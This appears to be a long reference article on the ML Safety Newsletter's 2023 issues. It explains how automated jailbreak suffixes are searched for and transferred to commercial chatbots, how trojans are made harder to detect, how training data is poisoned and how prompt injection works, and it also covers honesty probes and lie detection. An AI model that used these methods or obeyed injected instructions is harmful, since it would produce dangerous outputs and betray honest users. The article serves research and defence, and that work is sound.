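# The ML Safety Newsletter in 2023: jailbreaks, honesty and representation engineering

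## The newsletter, its publisher and its 2023 issues

The ML Safety Newsletter summarizes technical research on the safety of machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, publishes it. A typical issue covers seven or eight recent papers in a paragraph or two each and a handful more in a sentence each, with links to the originals. The first issue appeared in about 2021. Issues 8, 9 and 10 came out in 2023, when CAIS also started a second newsletter, for general readers, and gathered signatures for a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

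In the opening of issue 8, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described the newsletter as part of a "larger community building effort". It was meant to cover experimental safety research in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". The word "palatable" suggests that the editors expected some resistance from those readers; by issue 9 they had changed it to "accessible". The sentence describing the newsletter began "I am writing" in the third issue, *mlsn 3 neurips safety paper roundup*, and "CAIS is writing" in later issues, so one person's project had become an organisation's. In *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year, CAIS listed both its newsletters under advocacy, as a way of giving the public accurate information, rather than under field-building, its heading for work that supports researchers.

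Hendrycks is the one writer named on every issue. Two forum accounts, TW123 and Dan H (Hendrycks's own), posted issue 8, and a third, joshc, apparently posted issue 7. The entries are unsigned, so readers cannot tell who judged a given paper.

### The four categories

The editors sort most papers into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. ML Safety, a community of researchers with its own website, defines all four in terms of hazards.

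Robustness is the ability of a system to withstand hazards. TW123 and Dan H (2023), in *[MLSN #8]*, gave the example of test-time adaptation, a technique in which a model adjusts itself during use to data unlike its training data. An attacker can add malicious images to the incoming data to distort these adjustments, so that the model makes wrong predictions about clean images too. The attacker can try to reduce accuracy in general or cause an error on one chosen image. In the stealthiest version, the model fails on the chosen image but stays accurate on everything else, so an operator who watches only the average score would not notice the attack.

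Monitoring means identifying hazards, often by looking inside a model. Issue 8 covered an attempt to isolate the parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that complete a certain kind of sentence. Given "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a book to", the model should supply "Ann", the indirect object. Researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, hope that understanding many small parts will add up to a rigorous account of the whole network. Studying one grammatical task in a small model is a modest start, and the editors were careful to present the larger hope as a belief of the field.

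In this scheme, alignment means reducing hazards inherent in the ML system, such as dishonesty or a drive for power. Issue 10, which opens with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, covers this category under the heading "Control". One of the two papers under that heading describes training language models in a simulated society. Each model answers questions, sends its answers to other models and receives their feedback. The researchers then train models to imitate the group's answers and ratings. Most alignment methods train a model to please a single conversational partner. The editors reported that the social method generalised better and was more resistant to attack.

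Systemic safety covers hazards in a system's wider setting, such as institutions, security and competition between developers. In issue 9, the Center for AI Safety summarised a plan for checking whether a company has followed rules on large training runs, if governments ever make such rules. Specialised chips in data centres would periodically log their memory, and the company would have to prove that permitted training methods had produced those logs, without having to give its data or settings directly to inspectors. The plan depends on a standard for what counts as a safe training run, and the editors pointed out that none existed.

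The categories overlap. For example, Issue 8 lists a study of proxy gaming under robustness, though it could as easily belong under alignment. In proxy gaming, a model scores well on a stand-in measure but fails at the goal behind it.

### Dates and contents

Issue 8 appeared on 20 February 2023. Issue 9 came out shortly after 10 April, since CAIS wrote in it that its other newsletter, which began that day, had "just launched". Issue 10 came out between 5 and 19 September, the dates of the posts on either side of it in Dan H's list. Issue 7 came out between December 2022 and 20 February 2023, so it may belong to either year.

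| Issue | Date | Headline items | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | December 2022 to February 2023 | "Lie detection" for language models; trojans that are harder to detect; sudden late learning ("grokking") | Mostly about what goes on inside networks |
| 8 | 20 February 2023 | A circuit in GPT-2 small; law as a guide for AI; consensus statements; proxy gaming | The widest range of disciplines |
| 9 | About April 2023 | Reading predictions layer by layer; the MACHIAVELLI benchmark; verifying training runs; natural selection and AI | More policy and a conceptual argument |
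| 10 | 5 to 19 September 2023 | Automated jailbreaks; tracing the influence of training data; editing activations for honesty; catastrophic risks | Attacks on commercial chatbots come first |
| 11 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Two items in Issue 7, the lie detector and the evasive trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), began lines of work that the later issues took up. The issue also covered research far removed from language models. In one experiment that CAIS described, simulated agents gather berries, including one kind whose poison acts after a delay. Where eating the poisonous berry is taboo, agents can earn a reward for punishing those who eat it. When the experimenters added a second, pointless taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned to avoid the poisonous one faster. The editors took this as a hint that arbitrary norms might help future AI agents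 learn to cooperate.

Between February and September, the experiments covered in the newsletter moved to newer language models. The leading language-model entry in issue 8 concerns GPT-2 small, which was already old. The leading one in issue 10 concerns GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude and Llama 2, all current at the time, and another entry in that issue concerns ChatGPT giving out information about pandemic pathogens. The Center for AI Safety also increased its coverage of governance. In issue 10 it covered methods for proving what data a developer had used, four possible kinds of international institution, and a $20 million government prize for using language models to find security flaws in code.

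### How an entry works

The editors usually begin with a problem, then describe what the researchers did and found, and end with a link. They name no authors and give few figures. Their own comments are short and most often note a method's limits. Issue 10, for example, covered influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a training example shapes a model. The editors wrote that the researchers could apply it to only part of the data and part of the model, and that its value for reducing risk had not yet been shown.

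Issue 8 covers a paper in which researchers asked people for their opinions on political questions, such as whether speed limits should be lowered, and had a language model draft statements that the whole group could accept. Participants rated these statements highly, even above those written by humans. The editors noted that the researchers "don't appear to discuss" whether the statements won approval by being watered down, which would make them less useful as a guide to action, but still called the paper a promising step.

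The editors' objection is a good one. A group split over speed limits can agree unanimously that road safety matters and still not have settled on a limit. Approval ratings measure how acceptable a statement is, and statements tend to become more acceptable as they say less. Training a model to earn high ratings can therefore push it toward bland statements. This is the same proxy gaming that the editors explained elsewhere in the issue, though they did not draw the connection. Testing the objection would require a second score, for instance from outside readers who judge whether each statement commits the group to any policy. The editors hedged their wording and offered no evidence that the statements were vaguer. A careful referee would raise the question, but a reader of the summary should not take it for a refutation.

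The entry on law, in the same issue, discusses the problem that alignment researchers call specification. Nobody can write instructions for an AI system that cover every circumstance, so the instructions have to extend sensibly to cases their author never imagined. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for centuries. Some laws are rules, like a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Others are standards, like a duty to act with reasonable caution at a railway crossing, and courts have decided case by case what such phrases mean. The paper suggests holding AI systems to the fiduciary standard, the duty of loyalty and care that a trustee owes to a beneficiary.

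He also tested language models' understanding of that standard, using thousands of US court opinions. The original GPT-3 could not accurately predict how courts had evaluated fiduciary duty, but later models in the GPT-3.5 series could do so with what the editors called "relatively high accuracy".

That is evidence about knowledge, but a model that predicts very well what a judge would call disloyal may still act disloyally. The editors thought legal standards would leave many of the most serious alignment problems unsolved but could improve on current ways of specifying what an AI should do. They gave no accuracy figure, so "relatively high" is hard to interpret. They also did not mention that the newer models might have been trained on some of the same opinions, in which case part of the improvement could be recall.

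### A second newsletter and a statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched the *AI Safety Newsletter* on 10 April 2023. CAIS announced it in issue 9 of the *ML Safety Newsletter* as more frequent, broader in subject and meant for a wider audience. The new newsletter had reached issue 28 by 23 December. On its home page, CAIS recommends the *ML Safety Newsletter* "for highly technical safety news".

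The two newsletters were meant for different readers, but their subjects overlapped. The non-technical newsletter told general readers about the natural-selection argument on 18 April, trojan attacks on language models on 9 May and automated jailbreaks on 1 August. The technical newsletter led with the jailbreaks some weeks later, in September, so machine learning researchers could at times get technical news sooner from the non-technical one.

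In December, CAIS said the two newsletters had over 7,500 subscribers combined. It gave no separate figures, so the total does not show how many people read the ML Safety Newsletter or how many of those readers were machine learning researchers, its intended audience.

CAIS reached far more people with a one-sentence statement it published on 30 May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *AI Safety Newsletter* covered it on 6 June.

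Governments responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, said when asked about the statement that the risks of AI had to be dealt with before its opportunities could be seized. The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her State of the Union address. CAIS concluded that it had "significantly affected the thinking" of leaders in the United States and Britain. The quotations support a weaker claim, that officials had to have an answer ready, and Jean-Pierre's answer did not mention extinction. CAIS's claim that the statement made concern about extinction risk a respectable public opinion is better supported, since a president of the Commission does not normally quote a fringe view with approval.

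Critics replied that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable of such disasters and that the fear of them was a distraction. Hendrycks answered on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to neglect either present or future harms. The disagreement is partly about whether political attention to one risk reduces attention to others. CAIS could list the front pages that covered the statement, but such a list does not show which other stories, if any, were displaced.

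### CAIS's own papers

Several of the papers in the 2023 issues were CAIS's own work. In its year-end review, CAIS claimed two of the seven main entries in issue 9: the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures deception and power-seeking in game-playing agents, and Hendrycks's paper on natural selection. It apparently also claimed three of the eight in issue 10: the automated jailbreaks, the tests against unforeseen attacks on image classifiers, and the overview of catastrophic risks. The review gives no title for the image-classifier work, so that match is based on a description. The total is five of fifteen, but it may be higher because the review lists only highlights.

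None of the five entries mentions the connection. They attribute the jailbreaks to "a new paper" and the image attacks to "researchers". The most likely reason is house style, since the editors named no authors for anyone's work, and readers could find the names by following the links. But a digest is mainly a selection of papers that deserve attention, and readers of issue 10 couldn't tell from the page that the publisher had helped write the lead item. CAIS handled this better a few weeks later in issue 23 of the *AI Safety Newsletter*, where it introduced the work on representation engineering as "the latest paper from the Center for AI Safety and collaborators".

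Issue 9 also announced $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation, with up to $800,000 for a single project, without mentioning any involvement by CAIS. In December, CAIS said it had helped to initiate and advise a $20 million fund at the same foundation.

### After 2023

The technical newsletter slowed down. According to Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *ML Safety Newsletter*, issue 14 came out around the middle of 2025, so only issues 11 to 13 appeared over most of the previous two years. The directory lists Hendrycks and Alice Blair as authors. Blair writes on her forum profile, "I write the ML Safety Newsletter".

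By issue 16, from about September 2025, the ML Safety Newsletter had dropped its four categories. The issue's opening item, *Prophet Arena*, shows the new format: a one-sentence summary under "TLDR", an account of the research, and a passage headed "Why This Matters". The item describes a test in which language models forecast world events. Most of them did better than the average human forecaster on a prediction market, but all did worse than the best humans. The closing passage explains how cheap forecasting might help organisations prepare for wars or pandemics. Issue 16 has three items where issue 10 had eight, so there is room to argue why each one matters, which the 2023 editors had usually left to the reader. The editors now also name the groups behind the research, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

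Issue 17 followed on 19 November 2025, issue 18 on 20 January 2026 and issue 19, on honesty, disempowerment and cybersecurity, on 12 March 2026. The Center for AI Safety's general newsletter, the *AI Safety Newsletter*, has come out more often. It reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026, with Laura Hiscott as first-named author. Its sign-up page lists over 23,000 readers, three times the two newsletters' combined readership at the end of 2023.

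## Automated jailbreaks, trojans and the defences against them

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. Before the summer of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing elaborate scenarios, and many were brittle. The lead item of issue 10 covered an automated way to find them. Andy Zou and five colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, CAIS, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI had published the method that July in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

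### What the search looks for

The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of text, called a suffix, after it. A program varies the suffix and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing. The program can ignore the rest of the reply because a language model writes each piece of a word based on what came before, and a reply that opens with agreement usually goes on to give what the user asked for. To find promising changes, the program needs the model's internal numbers, so it has to run on an open model that anyone can download.

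One suffix can work for many requests because the program scores each candidate on a set of requests. A change that helps with only one request is unlikely to be kept, so the remaining text pushes the model towards agreeing to requests in general. Some suffixes were partly readable, with fragments that resembled an instruction to agree, while others looked like noise.

Transfer means that an attack built on one model also works on another whose internals the attacker cannot see. The researchers built their suffixes on several open models at once, which favours text that does not depend on any one model's quirks. They then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots.

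### Success rates, and the wrong model

The researchers wrote 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous advice, and tested the commercial models on 388 of them. They counted a success whenever a model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which a person sometimes had to judge. The rates therefore measure how often the models tried to comply, and even a confused or wrong answer could count as a success.

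| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In issue 10 the Center for AI Safety gave attack success rates of 47% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. These match the last column, with the GPT-4 figure rounded. The editors wrote that the attacks succeed in that share "of cases", which a reader would take to mean one attack per request. With a single short suffix the rate for PaLM-2 falls to about 36%, and even that is inflated, because the researchers drew eight replies from PaLM-2 each time and counted a success if any of them complied. Counting a success when any of several attempts works is a fair measure of the danger, since a real attacker can try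 more than once, but a poor measure of how well one universal string works.

The editors also wrote that the researchers had developed the attacks on Llama 2, Meta's open model. That is wrong for the figures they quoted, which were for transferred suffixes developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, two smaller families of open chatbots. In a separate experiment, the researchers did develop a suffix on Llama 2, and it worked on 84% of new requests to the same model. The editors seem to have merged the two experiments. In its general newsletter of 1 August, the Center for AI Safety had used looser and therefore safer wording, referring to open models "such as" Llama 2.

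The slip matters because the choice of model is part of the explanation for why the attacks transfer. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers on image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer best between a model and its copies. GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial target. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" warned that the low success rate against Claude 2 might be misleading for the same reason, since the researchers had no comparable copy of it. Suffixes built on models trained on Claude's outputs did transfer better on average than others, but that average covers several target models, so it does not show whether Claude accounted for the gain. Copying cannot fully explain the transfer, given the results on PaLM-2. Models trained on similar text may also learn the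 same useful but fragile patterns.

The 2.1% figure for Claude 2 also covers only the fully automatic attack. Anthropic's chat interface appeared to screen requests before they reached the model, and the researchers got past this screening in at least one case by adding a step by hand. With GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and got answers to nearly all of them. Even so, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* went too far in calling safety controls "almost useless" against the attack, since that was true of GPT-3.5 but Claude 2's controls held in most cases.

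### Did the work create a field?

In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety claimed that this work "created the field of automatic adversarial attacks for LLMs" (large language models). Zou, Wang and colleagues called it the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method" in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page from the AI security company Gray Swan.

Automated attacks on language models date back to at least 2019. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for short strings that cause a chosen error when added to any input. One such string cut a classifier's accuracy on a reasoning task from 89.94% to 0.55%, and others made GPT-2 produce racist text. The strings also transferred to other models on every task the researchers tried. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*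 (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, March 2023) describes a search for harmless-looking prompts that a model would complete with abuse of a named celebrity.

These methods could not reliably defeat a chatbot with safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two of them on Vicuna in June, and the better one produced the target toxic words 8% of the time. They predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed. Zou's team, which included Carlini and Nasr, presented such an attack a month later.

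The July paper makes a more modest claim, to be the first to show automatically generated universal jailbreaks transferring reliably across many language models. That claim is well supported. The paper describes its method as slight modifications of existing techniques, and its own comparison supports this. On Vicuna, an older search method, AutoPrompt, worked as well as the new search when placed inside the new procedure, with both succeeding on 98% of new requests. On Llama 2, the older search succeeded on 35% and the new one on 84%. It would be more accurate than CAIS's description to say that the work turned an existing line of research into a practical threat to commercial products, which is also why so many people then took up that research.

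### Why defences look better than they are

The editors of issue 10 expected language model developers to face the same problems as computer vision researchers, who had published several thousand papers on robustness in a decade while simple attacks still fooled the best classifiers. They linked to several early defences against the new attack, but warned that researchers want their own defences to look strong and usually choose the attacks used to test them.

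A failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this by constructing cases where brute-force search had shown that a successful input existed. The standard attacks still failed to find it, so a researcher relying on them would have declared the model safe.

The remedy is to let the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it. CAIS had reported an example in issue 7, in which researchers added a detector for odd characters and words to a text classifier and required attackers to fool both. Accuracy under attack still improved significantly. In issue 9 the editors reported that another defence for text classifiers did better "on several benchmarks". They did not say whether anyone had designed an attack against it, which was the key question under the standard they set out a few months later.

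The first practical response to the jailbreaks was to block the known strings. Zou's team had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their published examples to stop working. Blocking particular suffixes does not stop the search that produced them. Filters that screen a model's inputs are a more general defence, but Zou's team pointed out that similar detectors had always failed in computer vision once attackers targeted the detector too. Training a model on attacks is the best-tested defence for image classifiers, but it reduces their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some of the same researchers later turned to circuit breakers, which act on a model's activations.

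None of this was a general solution. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in her talk *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that progress on defences had been "extremely slow" while attacks multiplied. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, reported the clearest case of an overrated defence on its *News* page in July 2025. It had attacked a system protected by several layers of filters. Conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time on requests with catastrophic potential, while an attack designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time.

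### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

The second item in issue 10 raised the same concern about image classifiers. Most research on them assumes an attacker who changes every pixel by a tiny amount, and most defences train the model against that attacker. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, heavily revised in 2023) examines how models cope with attacks their developers did not foresee. It introduces eighteen new attacks. Some lay wood grain, snowflakes or coloured polygons over a picture and adjust the pattern to mislead the model as much as possible. Developers may not train on the attacks in the paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA. The main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of these attacks, seven new and one adapted from earlier work.

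The editors reported that the score rose from 1% for ResNet-50, a standard older classifier, to 19.1% for the much newer ConvNeXt-V2-huge. They copied these figures from a sentence in the paper, but its main results table gives 1.6% and 17.7% for these models. The 19.1% appears elsewhere in the paper beside a smaller ConvNeXt-V2 model, so the researchers probably mixed up the two. With either pair of figures, the trend is the same. Years of general progress in computer vision had made classifiers somewhat more robust to strange attacks, without anyone aiming for it.

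DINOv2, a model that learned from a very large set of unlabelled images and had no training against attacks, scored best at 27.7%, though it still misclassified nearly three-quarters of the attacked images. The editors rightly found this interesting but left out the runner-up, a smaller model of the same general design that was trained against tiny pixel changes and scored 25.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary images was lower, 76.8% against DINOv2's 86.1%, though its size may explain part of that gap. The trade-off was clearer with ResNet-50, where training against one kind of small change raised the score from 1.6% to 13.9% but cut ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 56.1%. Defensive training therefore helped against attacks it had not covered, but few product developers would accept the loss of accuracy.

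The editors covered images in an issue about chatbots because future AI agents might work from screenshots, and a web page could then carry an attack in its background. Carlini and colleagues had already tested part of this idea. Their text attacks on language models mostly failed, but when a model also accepted images, they could alter an image to make the model produce almost any output they chose. An attacker can adjust an image's many thousands of values smoothly, but can change text only in discrete steps.

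### Trojans and poisoned training data

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can plant a weakness, called a trojan or backdoor, instead of searching for one. Ordinary testing will miss a trojan unless the tester happens to use its trigger.

Issue 7 covered a paper on making image trojans more evasive. The researchers planted trojans that made a classifier fail when it saw a trigger. They also trained the model so that its parameters and activations would resemble those of a clean model and as few patterns as possible would set off the trojan. They then ran existing detection methods, including some designed to predict which wrong answer the trojan forces. The editors reported that the new trojans were slightly harder to detect and "substantially harder to reverse engineer". This would make a trojaned model harder to repair, because a repair requires knowing what the trojan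 does.

In issue 8, CAIS devoted one sentence to an attack on code-writing models. The attackers put their poisoned examples in docstrings, the explanatory text programmers attach to code, and not in the code itself. Some tools for removing vulnerabilities from training data missed them. A tool that inspects only working code would miss docstrings, but a language model learns from them too. The editors did not report how often the trained models produced insecure code.

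Issue 9 was equally brief about a paper on relatively cheap ways to poison very large datasets. Developers collect such data from the public web and cannot check it all by hand, so anyone who controls some of the pages may be able to influence the model. The editors didn't say how much an attack would cost or how much poisoned data it would need, which readers would have to know to judge how worried to be. They also didn't explain how a developer might detect the tampering.

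CAIS also helped run the Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, with a new track on attacking large language models. Such a contest separates those who plant trojans from those who look for them, which removes the incentive the editors had warned about. In its year-end review, CAIS reported over 125 teams and over 3,400 submissions, but not how many trojans the teams found, so the figures show interest in the problem but don't measure progress.

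Later work on poisoning has focused on removing a model's safeguards. In December 2023 FAR.AI found that 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, were enough to remove core safeguards from GPT-4 through the service that lets customers fine-tune it. In October 2024 it reported that it had tested poisoned training data on 23 models from eight series and found larger models more vulnerable.

Developers can also defend a model by filtering dangerous information out of its training data. In issue 16, the Center for AI Safety described two projects that did this. In one, the models kept their general ability and became much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Those models were small, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and the filtering does not help when an attacker supplies the missing information while using the model.

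### Prompt injection

Attackers can also target a model through the text it reads. Issue 9 covered a catalogue of such threats to language models connected to search engines, other software and private data. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions on a public website, and a model that retrieves the page may follow them as if they came from its user. The catalogue also included ways to leak a user's private data through indirect channels. The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies should be very cautious about letting models read from and write to services they do not control.

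In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a page that a user's assistant reads. Unlike someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a harmful answer, this user is honest and may never see the attack. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions does little to help them, because an instruction to forward an email is harmless in most settings, so the model has to work out who is giving it.

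By 2025 researchers could measure how well AI agents resisted hostile instructions. Issue 16 reported on a public competition in which thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts to push agents towards 44 malicious goals. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute selected 4,700 of the most broadly effective attacks as a benchmark. One attack per goal produced between 20% and 70% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per goal produced nearly all of them in most models. Larger models were hardly safer than smaller ones. Because the attacks were chosen for their effectiveness, these rates measure what an attacker who already has strong attacks can do, rather than the risk in typical use.

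### Safeguards in 2026

A model that complies with a harmful request is more dangerous now than in 2023, because it can supply more expert knowledge. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to break each of four leading models. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every field tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost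 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same tools would cost more than $14,000.

This is real progress for the two strongest models, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 results, that language models would stay as easy to fool as image classifiers. FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in layered defences, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check a model's reasoning. But its main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's own 2025 result, a system that had stopped every conventional attack failed against one designed for it, which is a good reason not to treat the two clean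 scores as proof of security.

Progress has also been uneven. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and low-skill attackers got past them 98% to 100% of the time in every field. One jailbreak that had been public since the previous version of the model still worked, word for word.

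## Detecting and steering honesty inside a language model

A language model is honest if it says what it internally represents as true, and truthful if what it says is true. A badly informed model can therefore be honest and wrong. A false answer is dishonest only if the model represents the right answer and says something else. In issue 7, CAIS asked whether researchers could build "lie detectors" that distinguish dishonest answers from honest mistakes. Most of the methods researchers proposed over the following year read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

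### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding knowledge inside a model without labels showing which statements are true. The researchers take yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then record the model's activations as it processes each version. The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations for all "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No".

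A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations converted to a number between 0 and 1, then estimates the probability that each version is true. Call these p(x+) for "Yes" and p(x−) for "No". Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The left-hand term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one, and the right-hand term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the probabilities add up to 1.1, so the left-hand term is 0.1² = 0.01. The right-hand term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, which brings the total loss to 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but its confidence term is 0.25. Without that term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything.

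Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' ordinary answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% once the researchers had adjusted the outputs so that each answer came up half the time. CAIS reported a 4% gain, which is measured against the adjusted answers. The averages reasonably exclude a sixth model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 alone accounts for well over half of the gain, and on RoBERTa the method did slightly worse than the adjusted answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

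CAIS took the gain as a sign that models encode more about truth than their answers reveal. It suggested that models often "lie" because they imitate popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. That explanation fits the result poorly, because the datasets ask things like whether a film review is positive or which ending suits a story, and no popular misconception would lead a model to call a glowing review negative. The models were probably just bad at answering in the required form, since the adjustment alone had raised their accuracy by 4.4 points, slightly more than the method then added.

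Burns and colleagues came closer to testing dishonesty when they put wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers. They did not test the method on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

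### What the probe finds

In issue 7, CAIS warned that nobody knew how to ensure that the method found a model's knowledge and not the lies it might tell. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023), showed that the worry was justified. The paper first showed that a probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The probe only has to give (1, 0) to questions with the property and (0, 1) to the rest. In principle, then, every such property passes the consistency test of Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features other than truth would.

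The proof does not show that training would ever find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Even when the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, nearly half the probes learned her opinion on the questions that attitude affected.

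These distractions were artificial, and without them the probes did track the content of the reviews. But the method was meant for questions that humans cannot answer, where nobody could check whether a probe had found the truth or a distraction like Alice. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a follow-up from 2024, explains that contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the "Yes" or "No", and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

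### Inference-time intervention

A probe can show that a model's activations correlate with truth without showing that the model uses them to choose its answers. One way to test this is to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to provoke common misconceptions.

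The researchers first trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Unlike Burns and colleagues, they used answers labelled true or false. In LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, the probes on most heads did little better than chance, but the best one separated true from false answers 83.3% of the time. The researchers picked the 48 best heads and, for each, found the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. They then shifted each chosen head's activation along its direction by a fixed amount before the model wrote each new word of a reply.

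| Model | True answers, before and after | True and informative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The right-hand column multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could get a perfect score for truth by always replying "I have no comment". In their summary, Li and colleagues described Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but those figures are combined scores.

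In issue 10, the Center for AI Safety reported that more truthful models are less helpful because they are more likely to refuse to answer, but it gave no figures. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives a rough estimate of the share of informative answers. By this estimate, Vicuna's share fell from about 93% to 84%, while Alpaca's barely changed. Stronger steering reduces helpfulness further, and past a certain strength the combined score falls.

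The editors also left out that putting a few correctly answered questions in the prompt, a simpler method, worked better. It raised LLaMA-7B's combined score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% from changing the model's activations. Doing both raised the score to 51.4%. Changing the activations also improved results on other tests without further training, adding 1.5 points on one set of trivia questions and about 4.5 points on two other benchmarks.

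Li and colleagues also tried steering LLaMA-7B along the direction that contrast-consistent search finds. This raised the combined score only from 30.5% to 33.4%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction and 42.3% for their own direction. Contrast-consistent search used less information than their method, but the result fits the suspicion that the search often finds something other than what drives the model's answers.

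### Representation engineering

In October 2023 a team led by CAIS researchers extended these ideas into a general programme in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). They looked for directions inside a model that stand for concepts such as honesty, morality and power, and used them to monitor the model and to change it.

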